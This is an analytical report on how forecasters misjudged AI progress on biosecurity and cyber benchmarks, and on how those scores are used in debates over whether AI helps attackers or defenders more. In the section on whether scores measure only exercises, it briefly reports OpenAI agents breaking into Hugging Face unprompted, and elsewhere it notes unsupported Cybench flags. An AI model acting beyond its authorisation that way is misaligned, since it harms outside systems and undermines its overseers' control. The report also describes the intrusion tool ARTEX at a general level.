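Forecasters most clearly underestimated AI progress on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

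In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants predicted that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, months after the survey.

The experts also gave conditional forecasts, which estimate a risk assuming something else happens. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team in early 2026.

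The fact that o3 met that condition early doesn't necessarily mean that experts now put the risk at 1.5%. Anyone who thought the match was at least five years away had to imagine AI advancing far faster than expected. The higher estimate may partly reflect other dangers in that scenario, not just the test score.

A later survey, conducted after o3's result was public, gives another reason for doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 other forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, even though the new definition also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Because the participants were different, this doesn't prove that the first group would have left its estimate unchanged. The forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave answers of 0.005% or less, and another quarter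 gave answers of 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

### Cyber scores and risk levels

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a broader survey, reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was not inclined to dismiss AI.

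Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score before the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
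| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The hacking forecast was the furthest off. Only 70% of the participants' 80% ranges for Cybench, the hacking benchmark, contained the result, compared with about 87% for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Epoch AI suggests, based on the participants' comments, that some felt the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from past scores, while others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

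The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models under its 2023 framework:

| Question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will cybersecurity rise from Low to Medium? | 60% | Yes |
| Will model autonomy rise from Low to Medium? | 65% | Yes |
| Will chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rise from Medium to High? | 30% | Disputed |
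| Will persuasion rise from Medium to High? | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The first two changes came within about three months of the survey. The third question became hard to judge in April 2025, when OpenAI replaced the framework. Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that they would treat the outcome as ambiguous, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, and therefore counted the forecast as an underestimate.

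Whether the forecasts look good depends on this ruling. On the two undisputed questions, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.14, clearly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Counting the biology question as a yes raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

Even if the answer is yes, the forecasters may still have judged the models correctly. Many doubted that AI would give novices meaningful help. OpenAI's first High designation in biology, in July 2025, was precautionary, and the laboratory trial that summer detected no effect on the main outcome. A 30% chance may have been too low for OpenAI's decision but reasonable as a prediction of what models could do for novices.

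Very few other forecasts cover risk levels. In Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025), the only forecaster expected High in April 2026 and Critical in April 2027. OpenAI declared High in February 2026 and Critical in September 2026, so both forecasts were again too late, though one person's answers are weak evidence.

AI Digest's second survey closed in January 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its forecasts run to the end of 2026, so it's too early to judge their final accuracy.

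### Time horizons in 2026

Forecasters again expected too little progress in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

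The experts' forecast implies that AI time horizons double about every seven months, close to the pace METR had measured since 2019. At the more recent pace of one doubling every 4.2 months, the forecast would have been about six hours.

The final result may be even higher. In November, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, as it was in METR's original paper, it would be roughly seven to ten hours. METR has changed its tasks since the spring, so this is only a rough comparison. But models may already have reached eight hours at 80% reliability, which the median expert in the same survey expected by 2030.

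Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes a similar experience in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). In January she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance it would be below 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and she had added some time in case progress was speeding up. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by year's end, if anyone could still measure it.

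A work week is about 40 hours, so METR's November figure is well above her first guess and well below her second. The year isn't over, and this comparison is rough too.

### Would a simple extrapolation have done better?

AISI's cyber results allow a small exercise. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. If the horizon doubles every d months, then a little over six months later, in April 2026, it should be

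16 minutes × 2^(6.3/d)

| Assumption | Horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | about 28 minutes |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | about 40 minutes |
| AISI's measurement of the frontier | roughly 2 hours |

Both extrapolations are far too low. The horizon would have had to double about every 2.2 months to reach two hours soon enough. Someone making this forecast in late 2025 would probably have used a doubling time of eight months, which was AISI's estimate in November.

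This is only an illustration and doesn't test AISI's trend, because Sonnet 4.5 may not lie on the fitted line. If the line was at 47 minutes when Sonnet 4.5 came out, a doubling time of 4.7 months would have led to exactly two hours. But 47 minutes is about three times Sonnet 4.5's measured horizon, so Sonnet 4.5 would have to be a very unrepresentative starting point to explain the whole gap. The two-hour figure is also imprecise.

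An extrapolation like this is still useful as a minimum. In the FRI survey, extending the recent trend would have given a higher and probably more accurate forecast than the expert median. But it can't predict a jump like the one in April 2026, so planners should also prepare for a horizon several times longer than the trend implies.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI advancing from early agents to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The organization's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened, and estimates that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months.

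The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power. The result for METR's 80% horizon also varies with the forecast used for comparison. The horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central version of the scenario's underlying model, but at only 66% of the pace on the scenario's published graph, which contained an error.

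The predictions about dangerous capabilities had no numbers attached, so they could only be judged informally. In that assessment, models were very good at helping human hackers, but it was unclear how well they could hack alone. Bioweapon capabilities were considered on track because OpenAI had moved to its High level and Anthropic to ASL-3, though both decisions were precautionary.

The scenario was too reassuring about how far ahead the leading company would be. It had competitors three to nine months behind, but AI Futures Project puts the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, which gives attackers more models of similar capability to choose from.

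The comparison covers only 2025, before the jump in cyber results the following spring. But not all forecasts for 2026 were too low either. On Metaculus, 143 forecasters expected the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, to reach 164 by the end of April. The actual score was 159.

### Were forecasters wrong about the models or the tests?

In several cases, forecasters seem to have been wrong about what models could already do. Binksmith and colleagues told participants that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that an American government test had found 45% for OpenAI's o1. Participants expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved their error.

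The time horizon forecast had a similar problem. METR had evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March, but its result came out only after FRI's survey had opened. Participants saw a record of 1.5 hours when a model with about twice that horizon already existed. Experts may also have had outdated information about virology. On AISI's private troubleshooting questions, a model first beat experts in mid-2024, but AISI didn't publish this until late 2025. AISI used different questions and compared models with individual experts, whereas the virology milestone required matching the best team, which was harder. Even so, earlier publication would probably have improved all three forecasts.

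Other errors may be due more to flaws in the test than to poor forecasting. The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high. When Epoch AI analyzed the forecasts, it doubted that faulty questions explained the shortfall, because it estimated that only 5–10% of the questions were faulty. OpenAI later audited the test and found flaws that made 88% almost impossible for a model that had not seen the answers, which makes faulty questions a more plausible explanation.

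The Cybench result may overstate real skill. Milner and colleagues found that 31% of their agents' Cybench flags were unsupported. If the same share of the 82% score were unsupported, about 57% would remain, slightly less than the forecasters predicted. This correction is speculative because the study tested other models under other conditions. Still, the forecasters may have been roughly right about skill even though they underestimated the score by 20 points.

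Forecasters can also overreact to news. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards.

### Did they do better on harm?

Participants in the AI Digest survey forecast real-world effects less accurately than they forecast scores. They predicted combined annualized revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the total reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Both questions required participants to predict how society would respond to better models, though neither is about harm.

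The laboratory trial with novices is closer to harm, and there the forecasts were too high. Forecasting Research Institute breaks down the median predictions for the share of participants who would complete the core sequence:

| Group | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
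| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists were worst at predicting how many novices would succeed, but they expected models to make the smallest relative difference, a ratio of 1.3. That matches the trial's later statistical estimate for the core sequence, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the other groups' ratios. The virologists misjudged how hard the work is for beginners more than they misjudged the effect of AI.

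When FRI asked again after the trial, 26 of 65 forecasters had lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 had left it unchanged and 9 had raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with access to AI models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial that would test these forecasts.

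Forecasts of cyber harm are rarely specific enough to score. In 2025, the State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, predicted that an AI-driven cyberattack would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. It later graded this "Partial", because the UN Security Council discussed AI risks in September 2026 but no attack was shown to have prompted an emergency debate. On a strict reading, the prediction failed. Even if it had come true, it would have been a better measure of how diplomats reacted to cyberattacks than of the damage the attacks caused.

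Even with a clear definition, forecasts of epidemics are hard to check because the events are so rare. The chance of ten years without an epidemic would be 97% if the annual risk stayed at 0.3% and 86% if it stayed at 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely help distinguish the two estimates. Even at 1.5%, it would take about 200 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The same problem affects estimates of how much safeguards would help. In FRI's first study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Policymakers can use these figures to compare options, but they have no track record for judging whether the estimates are right. They can't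 use forecasters' errors on test scores for this, because people who underestimated how well models would do on a virology test might still overestimate the harm those models would cause.

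## How are these trends used in comparisons of offense and defense, and which uses hold up?

Governments and companies have to plan their security without reliable forecasts of harm. Instead, many cite evaluation scores as a sign that AI favors attackers or as a reason to prepare. People draw very different conclusions from the same scores, partly because hardly anyone has a comparable measure of defense.

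### What do published assessments conclude?

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is the broadest review, and it doesn't conclude whether AI helps offense or defense more. Bengio and colleagues chart the best scores on four cyber benchmarks. Three cover triggering known flaws, solving professional-level hacking exercises and exploiting software automatically. The fourth, CyberSOCEval, tests whether a model can tell what a malicious program does from a record of its behavior, which is mainly a defender's job.

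Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They expect the answer to depend partly on who gets access to models, which research gets funding and what standards AI tools must meet. For example, defenders of critical systems struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, while attackers can use any tool that works.

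The review also uses incident and threat reports to estimate how much AI contributed to attack trends in 2024 and 2025. AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, which hacking benchmarks barely measure. It was probably only a secondary factor in the development of new attacks, which is much closer to what the benchmarks test. These estimates are tentative, but they give little sign that benchmark gains had led to a matching rise in attacks by then.

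For biology, the review charts models' scores as a percentage of experts' scores but doesn't compare offense with defense. Many of the protections it lists, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and reducing the spread of germs indoors, don't depend on how well a model answers virology questions, so there is no obvious defensive score to compare with the offensive one.

British agencies draw firmer conclusions about cyber. The NCSC notes in its assessment of the threat to 2027 that attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws within days, and it expects AI to shorten that time further. It sees only a remote chance that everyone will have AI for cyber defense by 2027, so it expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion of systems that are more vulnerable. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organizations to treat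 any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security.

In April 2026, UK ministers told business leaders in an open letter that the trajectory was clear and that they should plan for capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year. The heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, wrote more dramatically in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

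Companies that sell security products also cite the scores. Kiteworks' *AI Attack Autonomy Doubles Every 4.7 Months* bases its headline about attacks on AISI's estimate for a set of test tasks.

### Three common faults

A common mistake is to compare the best attacking model with the average organization's defenses. Evidence about which models attackers use comes from the FBI's analysis of attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX, an open-source tool that directs AI agents through an intrusion using whatever language model the user connects. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that these attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family, even though ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT.

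We would therefore learn little about most of today's attacks by testing GPT-6.2 Astra against a typical company network. A fairer comparison would test the cheap models against typical networks, and the best closed models against the well-defended networks that a state might target. Comparing the best model with average defenses makes sense only for a future date when ordinary attackers are likely to have a model that good.

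People also mistake a rate of improvement for a level of danger. Suppose an attack becomes practical once models have a time horizon of 16 hours, and horizons double every 4.7 months. Models that start at 16 minutes need about 28 months to get there, while models that start at two hours need about 14. The rate is the same, but defenders have half as long to prepare in the second case. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the number of attacks or the damage they do, either.

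The third fault is counting a dual-use score for only offense or only defense. In their chapter on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write that one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. That number matches DARPA's original count for all seven finalists combined, and their systems also patched 61% of the flaws. Anyone who cites the 77% as evidence of offensive skill should also count the patches as evidence of defensive skill. Bengio and colleagues discuss defensive uses of the same skill later in the chapter, but a reader who copies only the number will miss that discussion.

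### Is offense pulling ahead?

The case that AI favors offense depends more on speed and cheap labor than on any evaluation score. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) presents security researcher Florian Roth's argument. Like Zhuo and colleagues, he expects attacks to reach organizations that were never worth a skilled attacker's time, because agents can cheaply search forgotten web pages, old code and custom software for a way in.

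Roth also argues that better detection won't solve the problem, because an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. Defenders stop an intrusion in time only if

detection time + decision time + containment time < time the intruder needs

Suppose a company takes 10 minutes to detect an intruder and another 70 to stop the intrusion. It can stop an intrusion that takes three hours, but not one that takes an hour. Detecting the intruder in ten seconds would cut the total to about 70 minutes, which is still too slow for the one-hour intrusion. The FBI has seen intruders go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and Help Net Security describes some intrusions as taking minutes from first foothold to data theft.

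There is also evidence of wider attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents involving tools like ARTEX at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA did not say how many. According to CISA, the tools let attackers reach more organizations and try more routes, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they target.

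Attackers have therefore probably gained ground against poorly maintained systems. The evidence for this comes from incidents. The scores of the best closed models add little, because most of the ARTEX users the FBI studied were running cheaper models. People who cite the top scores as proof usually commit the first fault and often the second.

The argument is weaker for well-defended organizations. The new tools are faster but easier to detect, so a company that watches its network and lets its staff disconnect systems without waiting for approval has a good chance of stopping them. Incident reports also leave out most of the attacks that defenders blocked.

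### Do the scores measure only exercises?

Bengio and colleagues argue that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into real attacks. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students, yet solved nothing in a professional-level contest. Models that do well with access to a program's source code also don't reliably do well without it, and attackers often lack that access. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the NCSC make a similar point about a trial of frontier models in the government's own cyber defense.

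This is the most careful way to read a score, and it largely avoids the three faults because it makes no claim about whether offense or defense is winning. Weak evidence from the scores does not mean that the danger is small. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI had not yet carried out a complete real-world attack without human help, and that agents often lost track of long operations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. By December, two models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

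The FBI's findings are also a reason not to be reassured by a low score. If cheap models are good enough to break into banks and government agencies through neglected systems, a model can cause harm without doing well on the hardest tests.

### Are defenders gaining from the same progress?

The NCSC and AISI have both promoted this view. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, an NCSC official describes government teams using frontier models to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to uncover. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on uses such as making systems harder to attack and improving threat detection.

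Outside government, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized the related idea of "defensive acceleration" in 2023. He wants society to speed up the development of technologies that protect people. This is a proposal about what to build, so it could be right regardless of the current scores.

Some of the best opportunities for defenders lie in fixing ordinary security weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that these tools mostly exploit leaked or default passwords, badly configured cloud systems and similar weaknesses, rather than new software flaws. In July, AISI described using frontier models to look for such configuration mistakes on its own research platform. An organization can usually correct these mistakes itself, whereas it may have to wait months for a maintainer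 to fix a flaw in open-source software. Defenders who search their own systems first can therefore close many of the openings that attackers currently use.

But people who make this argument can also make a mismatched comparison, because a government team or a large software company with early access to the best models isn't a typical defender. The NCSC itself expects AI defense to take time to mature, and advises most organizations to get the basics right first. Defenders as a group benefit only to the extent that ordinary organizations fix the vulnerabilities the models find.

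### Can the scores serve as a warning clock?

Haigh, the Five Eyes agencies and Helen Toner all use progress at the frontier mainly as a sign of how soon defenders must be ready. Their argument requires only that defenders can use the adaptation buffer before a capability spreads, not that a test result predicts a real attack.

Defenders would also waste relatively little effort if AI progress slowed and the alarm proved false, because strong logins, tested backups and faster fixes stop human attackers too. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh acknowledges that his advice is more urgent but not new. He now recommends fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

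The three faults weaken this use of the scores less than they weaken the claim that offense is ahead. Predicting when a capability will arrive requires both a rate of improvement and a starting level. Comparing the best model with average defenses is also reasonable if the comparison is explicitly about a later date. The dual-use problem remains, because defenders will also have better models by then.

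These trends can still give no warning of some threats. ARTEX's developer released it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. It gave existing models better software to work with, which made them more useful to attackers, so nobody would have predicted it from the record scores of new models. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. Defenders also need to watch for new attack tools and falling prices.

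A warning should also specify what is coming and when. "Months" could mean three or 30, and the Five Eyes sentence doesn't include a specific capability, so nobody can check later whether it was right. Haigh's forecast for open models is loose, but it is specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Turning scores into risk estimates

Some researchers want to replace these informal readings with a model that includes attackers, defenders and damage. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) review the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and criticize many for relying only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. Meta's framework is an exception, because one outcome it warns about is a model that finds and exploits critical flaws in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". Testing the model alone can't show whether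 that has happened, because it also depends on the defenders.

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, in which each uncertain quantity is a node whose probabilities depend on the nodes that feed into it. The researchers can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion, then update the whole network when new evidence arrives.

A small invented network shows how this works. Evaluations suggest a 90% chance that a model can automate a certain kind of intrusion. Experts think there is a 50% chance that criminals will adopt it if it can. If both happen, the chance of a marked rise in successful intrusions within a year is 60%. Otherwise it is 20%. The chance that the model is both capable and widely adopted is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, so the overall chance of a rise is

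0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 38%

If better tests made it certain that the model was capable, the probability that intrusions rise would increase only from 38% to 40%. But if the experts' estimate of adoption were 20% or 80% instead of 50%, that probability would be 27% or 49%. Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If intrusions rise, the probability that criminals have adopted a capable model goes up from 45% to 71% (0.27/0.38).

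Evaluations can supply only some of the inputs that a full model needs:

| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Whether the model can do the task | Benchmarks, cyber ranges and red-team tests |
| How many attackers use it, and how often | Mostly expert judgment, with some help from incident reports |
| Whether defenders stop the attack | Mostly expert judgment, because few tests include active defenders |
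| Damage from each success | Records of past losses and expert judgment |

Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing and don't propose a single definitive threshold. The models by Murray and colleagues, which multiply several such inputs, better show how widely the results can vary. In their pilot, experts estimated success at one step with an AI model that had mastered Cybench, and the highest estimate was about 1.6 times the lowest. Estimates of how many attackers there are, or how much damage they do, can differ far more.

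Suppose the number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of 20 and the damage per success by a factor of 10. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, these two ranges and the range for the success rate combine into one whose top is about 45 times its bottom. Removing all the uncertainty about the success rate would reduce this only to about 44. More precise evaluations would therefore hardly improve such an estimate, while better data on attackers and losses could improve it a lot.

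Risk models are more useful for finding which assumptions matter, or for comparing two policies under the same assumptions, than for producing a single figure for expected harm.

### Rewriting a headline

Kiteworks' article explains how AISI's measure works and lists some caveats, which its headline does not. Most people who repeat "AI attack autonomy doubles every 4.7 months" will leave these details out. The table shows what they would need to add.

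| Missing detail | What AISI measured | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | A narrow set of cyber exercises | They test separate skills, not whole attacks |
| Success threshold | 80% | A 50% threshold gives much longer horizons |
| Token budget | 2.5 million per attempt | A larger budget lengthens the horizon and makes the recent trend steeper |
| Defenders | None working against the model | The model didn't have to avoid a security team |
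| Access | The best models at each date, which were closed | Most attackers face safeguards or use weaker models |
| Date | An estimate from February 2026, for models since late 2024 | Two newer models had beaten the trend by May |

The success threshold alone makes a big difference to the measured time horizon. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured a horizon of roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at 50% reliability, with two million tokens. If the 80% horizon were four to six times shorter, as in METR's original study, it would be only 30 to 45 minutes.

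With these details added, the claim could read as follows:

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best AI models' time horizon on a narrow set of cyber exercises had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the models faced no active defenders. The models were closed, so most attackers could use them only through services with safeguards. By May 2026, two newer models had exceeded the trend.

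This version still supports the conclusion that the best models' hacking skills are improving so quickly that a security plan based on what models could do a year ago is probably out of date. It doesn't show that attacks are doubling every 4.7 months, or that attackers are gaining on defenders. To show the latter, someone would also have to measure defense over the same period, for example by tracking how many organizations fix urgent flaws within a day or how long they take to isolate a compromised machine.
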